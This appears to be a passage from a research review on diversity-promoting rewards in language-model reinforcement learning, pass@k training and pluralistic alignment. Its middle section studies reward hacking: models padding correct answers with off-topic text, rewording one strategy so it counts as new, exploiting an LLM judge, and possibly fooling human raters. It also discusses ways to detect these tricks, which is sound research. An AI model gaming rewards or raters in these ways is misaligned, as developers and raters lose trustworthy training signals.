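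[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] = −p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is never positive, however original the wrong answer is. For sets of four, the table compares these advantages with those from ordinary correctness rewards.

| Chance of a correct answer | Correct, ordinary | Correct, pass@4 | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.656 | −0.1 | −0.073 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.063 | −0.5 | −0.063 |
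| 90% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | −0.9 | −0.0009 |

In each row, every pass@4 advantage is the ordinary advantage multiplied by (1 − p)³. So on any single prompt, pass@k training pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training, but less strongly. It doesn't favor new correct strategies over familiar ones. It does change the balance between prompts, because it gives almost no weight to those the model can already solve. With subsets of four from eight responses, a prompt contributes nothing once five responses are correct, because every subset then contains a correct answer.

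A pass@k reward can still preserve variety indirectly, because training stops concentrating on a common solution once it works often enough. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this reward led to more varied outputs, which then improved single-answer performance. Its formula, which *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) restates, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the set scores, so the training signal from easy prompts fades more slowly. At a 90% success rate with sets of four, a correct answer's advantage is about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 without the division. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports that larger values of k helped models solve more and harder problems, and that changing k gradually during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

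Giving hard prompts more weight can also reduce accuracy on easy ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with two artificial prompts, one that the model solves 86% of the time and one that it solves 10% of the time. Improving on one makes the model worse at the other. Training for pass@10 gives the easy prompt almost no weight, so a training step raises pass@10 but lowers the chance that a single answer is correct.

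The polychromic reward still provides a training signal on prompts the model has already solved. In the earlier pool with seven matching correct answers, pass@4 gives no signal, while the polychromic reward favours an eighth answer that uses a new method. Pass@k may be enough for a developer who mainly wants at least one success in many attempts, and it needs no judge to sort strategies, but it doesn't directly help someone who wants several good answers to the same question.

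### How Poly-EPO performed

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems, with eight responses per prompt and all 70 subsets of four. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that gives each response a bonus for belonging to a small cluster. The bonus used the same judge and the same clusters as Poly-EPO, so the second comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the set reward.

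On competition problems held out from training, Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%, and its lead generally grew with the number of attempts, k. Both baselines did better than the untrained base model on the first attempt, but the base model's answers were more varied, and from k = 32 it solved more of the problems than either baseline.

That reversal doesn't happen in every setting. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a GRPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the untrained version on five benchmarks. The trained model scored higher at every number of attempts tested. Its lead shrank from 23 points at one attempt (42.6% against 19.2%) to 7 points at 32 attempts (69.4% against 62.7%), so the untrained model might still overtake it with more attempts.

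Orney and colleagues also counted the distinct strategies among correct responses during training. The count began to fall under GRPO after about 200 steps, stayed roughly flat with the bonus, and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. The same model counted the strategies and sorted them for the reward, so the count partly measures how well Poly-EPO optimized its own reward. The pass@k results are stronger evidence because they depend only on checked answers. However, Poly-EPO also dropped GRPO's adjustment for response length, so the difference in pass@k between it and plain GRPO may not come entirely from the set reward.

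Variety didn't weaken majority voting, which picks the most common of several final answers. As the number of votes grew, Poly-EPO's winning answers were correct at least as often as the baselines', even though they got a smaller share of the votes.

Two simpler tasks had unlimited valid strategies. In one, the model had to find any pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. In the other, it had to multiply large numbers by breaking them into parts. GRPO quickly settled on a single successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. Poly-EPO also kept a wider range of wrong answers, as expected from a reward that gives them credit.

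The earlier experiments by Hamid and colleagues suggest that this kind of variety can help when conditions change. They trained agents to follow instructions in small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, and counted two attempts as different if the agents visited different rooms. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, alongside the best of four baselines. In the last two columns, the agents started from unfamiliar positions.

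| Task | Best baseline | Polychromic | Best baseline, new start | Polychromic, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 73.4% | 80.2% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Pickup | 56.0% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 47.8% | 47.0% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Bosslevel | 38.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Four Rooms | 92.6% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

The polychromic agents won clearly on three tasks and roughly tied on two from the usual starting positions, and they won on all five from new positions. An agent that knows several routes can presumably use another when its usual one no longer works. The method had to reset the simulation to intermediate states and rerun it from there, which is often impossible outside a simulator. Poly-EPO avoids these resets by treating each complete response as a single action.

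### Judging a set by the answer it leads to

A polychromic reward needs someone to define what counts as a different strategy. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by scoring a set on whether it helps the model reach a correct final answer. The model writes several solutions independently, then reads subsets of them and writes several new solutions from each subset. A subset's score is the share of these final solutions that are correct. The original solutions get their marginal set advantages from these scores, while the final solutions get ordinary rewards for being correct.

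This reward gives no credit for variety alone. In the second worked example, three matching answers are correct and the fourth is wrong. If the model can ignore the wrong answer when it combines the others, all four subsets lead to a correct solution, so every answer's advantage is zero. A wrong answer gets credit only when it makes a correct solution more likely, perhaps because it contains a useful step.

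Hamid and colleagues compared SPIRAL with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using the same number of training tokens per problem for both. When the models sampled independent answers, SPIRAL improved pass@k up to 11 times as efficiently as GRPO. When they repeatedly combined their answers in sets of four, SPIRAL's accuracy was up to about 15% higher. The two did about equally well when they wrote one longer answer or decided by majority vote. SPIRAL therefore helps mainly when there is a way to pick the right answer from many or combine several into a better one.

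SPIRAL's scores take more computation than counting clusters, because the model must generate several new solutions for every subset. The scores can also depend on the order in which the model reads the responses, which violates an assumption of the original method. Hamid and colleagues prove that sampling ordered subsets restores the guarantee, but they trained with unordered ones.

### Training a model to write the whole set at once

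The credit problem disappears if the model writes all its answers in one output, because the set is then a single response and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then list three distinct answers. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list, plus a format reward that discourages duplicates. When a question has only one right answer, this count is the same as a pass@3 reward.

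The researchers tested the method on medical diagnosis from a short list of symptoms, on questions with some of the supporting text removed, and on programming. The table compares the new method with sampling three times from a model trained to give one answer. Coverage is the study's score for correct answers in the set, and its scale differs between tasks.

| Task | Coverage, one at a time → list | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens for three answers |
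|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% | 1,191 → 677 |
| Questions with missing text | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% | 1,466 → 544 |
| Programming | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% | 512 → 235 |

The lists covered more correct answers and used at most about half as many tokens, because the model didn't repeat its reasoning. Prompting the single-answer model to write a list also helped with the first two tasks, but less than training did. In diagnosis, however, training made the first answer less accurate, which matters if a patient or doctor reads only that answer. Puri and colleagues list this as a limitation.

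The programming results overstate the variety of the answers because two programs count as different if their code is structured differently, even when they use the same algorithm. In one example from the study, two of the three programs turn both numbers into text and compare the lengths. They differ only in whether they first store the text or the lengths.

As with DPO on lists, users who each ask for a single answer may not see this variety. But a list is the right output for diagnosis, where a doctor wants to see the alternatives together.

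### What a human rating would have to supply

All of these rewards rely on answers that a program can check. Maths problems have known solutions, grid worlds have goals, and the diagnosis data comes with a list of accepted diagnoses. A program can't check which set of answers about banning cars from a city centre is best. The method works with any set score, so a rater's judgement could provide the score instead, but it would have to meet several requirements.

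Using human ratings as the set reward would require a large number of them. Poly-EPO's 850 training steps, with 128 prompts each, required scores for 108,800 pools of eight responses. If each response were 200 words long, a rater would need about six and a half minutes to read one pool, or 11,600 hours to read them all. Scoring all 70 subsets separately would mean reading 56,000 words per prompt, which takes almost four hours. The unbiasedness proof also covers randomly selected subsets, so scoring two per prompt would be enough in principle. The average update would then have the same direction and about half the size, but individual updates would be much noisier.

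The ratings would also have to reflect small differences. In the pool with seven matching answers, adding a correct new strategy raises a subset's score from 0.25 to 0.5, and adding a wrong one raises it to 0.375. On a scale from 1 to 5, these increases are one point and half a point. Human raters often disagree about differences that small. Random errors average out over many prompts, but consistent ones don't. If raters tend to prefer sets with longer answers, for example, training will make the answers longer.

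For both reasons, people would probably have to train a reward model to score sets instead of scoring them by hand. Its training data would need to include sets that differ by a single response, because those differences determine how much credit each response gets. Raters would also have to keep checking the reward model against new sets as training goes on.

Another option is to ask people simpler questions and compute the set score from their answers. A rater could read eight responses once, mark which are acceptable, and group them by the position they take. A formula could then score all 70 subsets of four, counting only positions with an acceptable response so that a bad response gains nothing from the other responses in its set. Researchers could also train two ordinary models on these judgements, one to predict quality and one to predict whether two responses take the same position.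 Raters would still need to rate some whole sets for anything the formula leaves out, such as whether a set treats the opposing sides fairly.

SPIRAL suggests a way to reduce raters' work on questions where users want an overview. The model could write several answers and combine a subset of them into one overview. A rater would judge only the overview, and each answer would earn credit for what it contributed. None of the studies here tried this. The method would reward only views that appear in the overview, so if the model always left out the least popular position, it would learn to stop writing answers that take that position.

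## How models exploit diversity rewards

Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, even when the developer didn't want it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With the polychromic reward, for example, wrong answers can earn credit from the correct ones in their set. Correct answers can also earn a diversity reward without adding variety. A response can include unrelated text, reword an old idea, or differ in a way that affects only the judge's score.

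### Padding a correct answer

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes a model trained with DQO, the paper's determinant method, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. At first, the quality reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then started an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

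Padding increases a response's reward because the answer check covers only the final answer, while the diversity credit depends on an embedding of all the text. If a model adds enough unrelated text to one of four identical responses to make its embedding completely different from the others, that response's diversity credit rises from 0.22 to 0.69, and it keeps its full reward for being correct.

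The researchers next multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt to reduce the reward for off-topic text. The model then padded its answers with text that resembled the prompt. After solving a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up and solved another about walking Bobby's dog.

Replacing the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response eliminated the exploit. However, the answer check was exact, while a reward model is a learned estimate that can have faults, and the paper lists the need for one as a limitation. A developer could instead remove everything after the final answer before measuring diversity. That would stop this exploit, but a model could still pad the text before the answer.

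A reward model also can't preserve quality if the diversity term is too strong. DQO normally adds 1 to each diagonal entry of its similarity table, which softens the penalty for near-copies. Lowering this to 0.1 cut the average reward on general instructions by almost half and raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 69% to 96%. With half the weight on diversity, the same change lowered the reward by only 7%.

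### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

On a hard problem, a model can produce a different solution more easily than a correct one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits which solutions can earn a diversity bonus. Its method, DIVER, adds the bonus to GRPO's reward for correctness. One version measures textual diversity, which is higher when a solution shares fewer runs of words with the others. Another measures equation diversity, the fraction of a solution's equations that appear in no other solution.

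To limit exploitation of its diversity bonus, DIVER caps the bonus, gradually reduces its weight during training, and gives it only to correct solutions. Hu and colleagues tested the correctness requirement by changing which responses could receive the bonus. When all responses could receive it, or only wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept responses shorter, but accuracy remained poor because wrong answers were still rewarded for being different.

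Giving the diversity reward only to correct answers doesn't stop padding, because the padded GSM8K answers were correct. DIVER's cap and shrinking weight limit how much padding can increase the reward, but they don't remove the incentive. Restricting the reward to correct answers also requires answers that a program can check. Open-ended tasks need a quality gate instead, which can be no more reliable than the reward model it uses.

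Hu and colleagues also present a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof has the same weakness as the earlier one for varied images. The more unusual of two correct solutions still earns a higher reward, so the proof gives no protection against exploitation.

### New wording for the same strategy

Rewording is harder to catch than padding, because every response can be correct, relevant and concise. Lee and colleagues studied rewording in mathematics, where a strategy is easier to define than a viewpoint. They count two correct solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or view it differently, such as with coordinates instead of pure geometry.

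They first checked whether people could apply this definition. Seventeen annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field labelled 80 pairs of solutions as the same or different, with two labels per pair. The two labels matched for 80% of the pairs, and the researchers decided the label for the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. If both labels were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.8 and 0.3, so the definition was much harder to apply outside algebra.

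GPT-5.2, which Lee and colleagues used as their main judge, matched the final human labels 85% of the time. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs where both annotators gave the same label, which leaves only 6 matches among the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is therefore reliable on clear cases, but its verdicts on borderline ones are weak evidence.

The researchers then used this judge to test five automatic measures on sets of four correct solutions. The measures were good at distinguishing sets with one strategy from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Switching to other embedding models didn't fix this, and the same pattern appeared on harder competition problems.

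Lee and colleagues give two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and standard setup steps. The median word overlap was 61%, which leaves less room for the strategy to affect the score. Second, rewording has a large effect. Changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0 adds nothing mathematically, but minor rewrites like this were enough to push solutions with the same strategy further apart than solutions with different strategies.

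Training can exploit a measure that has this weakness. Lee and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on competition-style problems for 100 steps, using GRPO, DQO and both versions of DIVER. They then estimated how many strategies would appear among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
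| DIVER, textual diversity | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equation diversity | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer strategies than the original. Some of the diversity methods look worse than GRPO, but this is less certain. Across three training runs of the 3B model with different random seeds, the diversity methods averaged 1.61 to 1.75, against 1.71 for GRPO, and the margins of error overlapped. The safer conclusion is that the diversity rewards preserved strategies no better than a reward for correctness alone.

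DIVER did maintain the scores it was rewarded for. To see where the variety came from, Lee and colleagues split its textual diversity into two parts:

textual diversity = s × (average distance within a strategy) + (1 − s) × (average distance between strategies)

Here s is the share of pairs that use the same strategy. Suppose s is 70%, and the average distance is 0.5 within a strategy and 0.6 between strategies. The score is then 0.53. If rewording raises the distance within a strategy to 0.6, the score rises to 0.60, even if s also rises to 90% and the strategies become less varied.

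In the real training run, 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from pairs that used the same strategy. In the equation version, equations likewise became much more varied within a strategy but changed little between strategies.

A DeepSeek model ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of cases, which Hu and colleagues used to argue that their variety was more than superficial. But the model rated completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and a set of four excellent solutions that all used the same strategy could do well on all of these.

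Losing strategies makes majority voting less accurate, because solutions that reword one strategy tend to repeat its mistakes. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models a strategy to follow for each solution and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was right 58.1% of the time when all the solutions followed one strategy and 64.9% when they covered four. Individual solutions were equally accurate on average in both cases, so the gain came from mixing strategies.

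### Pleasing the judge

A natural response is to have a language model count strategies during training, since GPT-5.2 could recognise them fairly well. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model, using an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge to save money. The judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem into clusters, and each solution earned a bonus that shrank as the size n of its cluster grew. They tried bonuses of 1/√n, a smoothed version of 1/√n, and 1/n.

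These formulas give a large bonus to a response that the judge wrongly puts in its own cluster. Suppose eight correct solutions use the same strategy, but the judge separates one because of its unusual notation. With 1/√n, that solution gets a bonus of 1 and the other seven get 0.38 each. Training then makes the unusual notation more common, even though the strategy is not new.

After training, the researchers counted strategies with both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, a held-out judge not used in the reward.

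| Training | Strategies counted by GPT (held out) | Strategies counted by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO, no diversity reward | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

With the 1/√n reward, the number of strategies fell 18% by Qwen's count and 38% by GPT's. All three versions ended up below ordinary GRPO on the held-out count. A developer who looked only at the Qwen scores could have concluded that the smoothed version was 5% better than GRPO, although GPT counted 16% fewer strategies for it than for GRPO.

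The best evidence of exploitation is a reversal in which judge counted more strategies. GPT counted more than Qwen for the original model and for GRPO, but fewer for all three models trained on Qwen's verdicts. With the 1/√n reward, the reversal happened within the first few training steps. A general loss of variety would lower both counts but wouldn't easily explain why Qwen's became higher.

Still, this was one small model trained on mathematics, and Lee and colleagues say that larger models need testing. The human labels were also for solutions from untrained base models, so GPT's 85% agreement with people may not hold for solutions from a model that has trained against another judge. Some of the gap between the judges could be GPT's error.

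This result also means that Poly-EPO's strategy count needs a held-out check, because the same model counted the strategies and judged them for the reward. Poly-EPO's higher pass@k doesn't show that it produces more strategies, because in Lee and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised the 3B model's pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4% while the number of strategies fell.

### Outliers, other languages and long openings

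A set can also get a good average score from one strange response. If five of six responses are identical and the sixth is completely unrelated, the mean distance over all pairs is 0.33. Each copy has an average distance of 0.2 from the others, so it gets a small bonus because of the sixth response. MoDA, the method from *Forty Shades of Blue*, measures each response's distance to its nearest neighbour instead, so the five copies get no bonus. But the strange response still gets the largest possible bonus, so the method also needs a quality gate.

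*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the nearest-neighbour distance as a multiplier when training image generators. The multiplier applies only to images with an above-average reward, so an ugly image isn't rewarded for being unusual. Neither method prevents rewording, because a measure that counts new wording as a new idea will also overstate the distance to the nearest neighbour.

A model can also score high on average distance by producing two groups of responses that are far apart, as in DQO's city experiment. The version trained on mean pairwise distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville in 85 of 100 answers. The version trained on the determinant named 11 cities, but 45 of its answers named Budapest. The chance that two random answers named different cities was about 62% with pairwise distance and 71% with the determinant.

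*Forty Shades of Blue* adds penalties for three more exploits: answers that are too long, answers in a different language from the prompt, and answers that mention the numbered role. Switching languages can make the same idea look new to an embedding model. The problem was severe for GLM-4-9B, and the researchers had to increase its language penalty at least a hundredfold.

Penalties like these work only against exploits the developer has noticed, and their strength may need adjusting for each model. The length penalty didn't stop GLM-4-9B from adding pointless preambles. The model was exploiting the quality reward, so a better diversity measure wouldn't have helped.

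An extremely high diversity score can be a warning sign. When trained on diversity alone, MoDA reached an average embedding distance of 0.993 between responses, and its accuracy on general tests fell to 10.7% when it used its roles. We would expect a distance that close to 1 from unrelated texts. Good answers to the same question usually share at least a topic, so they should be closer together. The full method with reasoning switched on reached 0.909 on open-ended prompts, which is high enough that someone should read the answers before treating the score as a success.

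A developer could measure the distances between responses in sets that people have already approved and investigate any model whose responses are much farther apart. This wouldn't catch rewording, which can raise a score without making it look suspicious.

### Using judges that disagree

A held-out judge catches some exploits that the developer hasn't anticipated, because it doesn't rely on a list of known exploits. But the developer has to keep it out of every decision about the model. If someone trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score, that choice also favours versions that happen to exploit the held-out judge. The held-out judge can also share a weakness with the judge used in training, especially if both come from the same family of models.

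A single held-out judge may not give a precise answer either. Lee and colleagues repeated their evaluation of the 3B models with Claude Sonnet 5, which also matched 85% of the human labels. The measured number of strategies fell after training with both judges. But DIVER's textual version was 15% below GRPO with GPT as the judge and only 2% below it with Claude.

During training, He et al. compare how highly an image ranks under the reward model in use with how it ranks under two others. They apply a KL penalty to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of the total, to keep the model from moving too far towards them.

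The test task required the image generator to draw legible text. HPSv3 is a quality score that was not used in training.

| Model | Text accuracy | HPSv3 quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO gained nearly as much text accuracy as plain GRPO without GRPO's loss in quality or variety. On a second task, which tested whether images matched complicated descriptions, it kept much more quality than plain GRPO but was still below the original model, at 9.27. The two extra reward models are also among the study's "unseen" measures, so HPSv3 is a fairer test than either of them.

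The same idea could work for sets of text. A developer could flag the sets that the training judge ranks much higher than other judges do, and pay people to read those first. None of the work discussed here tests this on language models, and it would miss exploits that all the judges rank highly.

### Could people be fooled too?

None of these studies trained a model on human judgments of sets, so we don't know how such a model would exploit its raters, though we know something about how people judge sets that weren't optimised for their approval.

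People are unlikely to reward complete nonsense. In the story experiment described earlier, students gave broken text the lowest possible diversity score. Padding after a good answer might score higher, particularly if raters follow an instruction to ignore quality or stop reading once they find the answer.

Crowd workers were also fairly good at telling rewording from new content in Tevet and Berant's short texts. The maths annotators found it harder to tell strategies apart, even though they had relevant degrees. People compared DQO's sets with the ordinary model's on 18 prompts. They judged DQO's sets more diverse on 17 prompts and the two equally diverse on the other. This suggests that people could see the variety, but they weren't asked whether it came from new ideas or new wording.

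Accuracy on ordinary sets can overstate how well raters would do during training. Suppose 5% of a model's rewordings fool raters, and each round of training doubles the odds that the model produces one of these rather than one they recognise. After five rounds, 63% of its rewordings would fool them. Raters would become less accurate even if they were just as careful as before, because the model would be producing more of the rewordings they miss.

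For the question about banning cars, a model might learn to open four answers as a shopkeeper, a commuter, a cyclist and a parent, then give each the same argument for a ban. A tired rater could easily count these as four viewpoints. The model might also include an argument against the ban that is too weak to persuade anyone. These examples are guesses, but in both the model would exploit the same gap between how an answer looks and what it adds.

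Human raters have some advantages over a fixed judge, since a developer can bring in new raters, ask them to explain their verdicts, and change the instructions when someone notices a trick. Asking raters to write down each answer's position before judging the set would make the shopkeeper trick harder to miss, though it would take more time.

Spot checks can be much cheaper than having people supply the reward. A developer could regularly take 200 pairs that the automatic score treated as different and ask two people whether the answers in each pair contain different ideas. With 200-word answers, the reading would take about 11 hours in total. If people called 10% of the pairs the same at the start of training and 25% later on, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance, and the developer should stop and find out what the model has learned. The checkers should not be the people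 whose verdicts trained the reward, since a model that has learned to fool one group of raters may fool them again during the check.

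## Whether diverse sets represent diverse people

A set can contain four positions that real people hold and still represent those people badly. If 80% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, a set that gives equal space to four positions on the ban could mislead a reader about local opinion, but it could also be just what the reader needs to think the question through. So we have to say what a set is meant to do before judging whether it represents people.

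### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Steerable pluralism means adapting faithfully to a stated perspective, such as a religion or a school of thought.

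In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the differences among three kinds of pluralism with a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. Under Overton pluralism, the model should present all three positions. Under distributional pluralism, it should give them in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers, respectively. Under steerable pluralism, it might be told to put access for people with limited mobility first, and its answer should follow that priority.

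Researchers disagree about whether adapting a model to an individual user is a form of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because a model can predict one person's preferences well without representing disagreement among many people.

Set ratings suit Overton pluralism best, since a rater who reads the whole set can notice a missing position. They suit distributional pluralism poorly, because raters rarely know what share of the population holds each view, and four answers can't show a split of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Sets add little for steerable pluralism, because someone who holds the requested view can judge a single response.

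### Coverage is not proportion

Suppose 80% of people favour answer A, 20% favour answer B, and the model samples each response independently. The results below follow from the formulas, not from an experiment.

A reward for sets that contain both answers is highest when the model gives each answer half the time. The calculation doesn't use the population's views, so the result would be the same even if 97% of people favoured one answer.

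Ordinary comparisons, by contrast, can train a model to give almost only the majority's preferred answer. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, A's reward under the Bradley–Terry model is 1.39 higher than B's. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of A by about a trillion, so the model practically always gives A. A β of 1 would produce an exact 80–20 split if the reference model gave both answers equally often, but the experiments described earlier used far smaller values for text.

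A developer could instead pick a person at random and reward the set if it contains that person's favoured answer. If the model gives A with probability p, the expected reward for a set of k responses is

0.8 × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] + 0.2 × [1 − pᵏ]

The best value of p depends on the size of the set.

| What earns the reward | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| One response matches a random person's view | 100% |
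| A set of two includes that person's view | 80% |
| A set of four includes it | 61% |
| A set of eight includes it | 55% |
| A set of any size includes both views | 50% |

Sets of two match the population here only because there are two answers. In the car-free streets example, the best policy for sets of two would give the three positions 61%, 35% and 3% of the time, so the smallest group's position would rarely appear.

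Scoring a set by how close its mix is to 80–20 doesn't work either, at least in small sets. With four responses and a squared penalty for the distance from 80%, the highest-scoring policy gives A 90% of the time, because sets vary less at random when the policy favors one answer more heavily. Subtracting an estimate of that variation, as multi-sample IPO does for its own loss, would move the optimum back to 80%.

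When survey results are available, developers may be able to match a population without set ratings. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, prompt a language model to answer surveys while playing many different characters, then choose and weight a small group of characters so that their combined answers match published results. On held-out questions from 14 waves of a US opinion survey, the average squared error was 0.014, and each survey cost about 80 cents. The method requires a survey on a related topic, and it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, not the arguments people would make in their own words.

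### Majority votes over sets

Rating sets also doesn't determine whose preferences count. Suppose raters compare sets of four answers, and 60 of 100 raters want as many A answers as possible while the other 40 want as many B answers as possible. A set of four As beats every other set by 60 votes to 40. If training rewards the winner, the minority's answer disappears, just as it would if raters compared single responses.

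The outcome changes if the developer asks raters whether a set contains at least one answer they would endorse. All 100 approve of a set with both answers, while only 60 approve of a set of four As. But by choosing this question, the developer has decided to ignore the majority's wish to exclude the other view. That may well be the right decision for a question about city planning, but it is a decision about fairness, which the developer can't settle by collecting more ratings.

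### Slates with proportional guarantees

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with a similar problem in committee elections. An older standard called justified representation protects groups large enough to deserve a seat. If n people elect a committee of k members, and a group of at least n/k people all approve of the same candidate, then at least one person in the group must approve of at least one committee member. With 100 people and five seats, a group needs 20 members to be protected. With four seats it needs 25, so a 20% minority would have no guarantee.

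Justified representation requires a slate to cover people's opinions, but not in proportion to how many people hold them. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side meets the standard, but a reader could easily conclude that opinion is evenly split.

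The original *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter standard, balanced justified representation. It assigns each person to one statement on the slate, with equal numbers of people per statement, apart from rounding. The slate fails if at least n/k people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below it. In the 80–20 example, a slate of five must have four statements for A and one for B. If it had three for A and two for B, 20 supporters of A would be assigned to a B statement, which is enough to make the slate fail.

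Their method for building such a slate uses a language model to write statements and to predict how each person would rate them:

1. Write the statement that a group of n/k people would support most strongly, judging the group by its least satisfied member.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set aside the n/k people who like it most.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate is full.

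Fish and colleagues prove that the method always meets the standard if the model writes and predicts perfectly. Because real models don't, Fish and colleagues also tested it on opinions about abortion. They collected detailed views from 100 US residents, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and had 100 other residents rate them. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

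Of the 100 people, 84 said the statement they were assigned captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", but the researchers had assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. That average was 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. Asking GPT-4o directly for a representative slate, with everyone's answers in the prompt, did nearly as well, with 78 people giving one of the top two ratings and an average of 5.15.

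The researchers then checked whether any statement on one slate could unite a group that the other slate had neglected. The largest such group had five people for their slate and nine for the direct one, below the 20 needed for a violation. The check covered only ten statements, so a statement outside those ten could still reveal a violation.

Boehmer and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect models. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, for example, a group must be 25% larger for the guarantee to cover it. They also limit the slate's total length instead of the number of statements, so larger groups get more words. Their system scored higher on average than four alternatives on drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city, although not every difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o supplied the scores, which makes this weaker evidence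 than the abortion study.

People in these studies rated single statements rather than whole sets, and the method kept track of who liked which one. So a developer can build a proportional set from single-response ratings, as long as the ratings aren't averaged across people first. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a final check in which participants vote on the slate alongside one another's statements. The slate would be adopted only if none of those statements revealed a neglected group.

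### Reward functions that split as raters do

A slate contains responses to one question for one group of people. To make a trained model reflect disagreement among raters, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with several weighted ones. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reward functions that score A higher must have 60% of the total weight.

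The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function. Choosing a policy at random according to the weights gives distributional pluralism, showing an answer from every policy gives a varied set, and letting the user choose a policy gives steerable pluralism.

A calibrated collection could contain one reward function per rater, but that would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that a much smaller collection is enough if some error is acceptable. The number of functions needed depends on the average squared error allowed, not on the number of raters, and halving that error at most doubles the bound. Removing reward functions that disagree with almost everyone also loses only a limited amount of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so in practice the researchers add reward models one at a time, training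 each to correct the errors left by the others.

On four datasets, collections of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than any single function that always sides with one response. The improvement tapered off at around six models. This is a fairly weak test, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. The advantage of several reward functions should appear after training, when a policy trained on just one of them would favour the majority. The study didn't train such policies. It used the reward models to rank 100 sampled responses per prompt, and their rankings differed.

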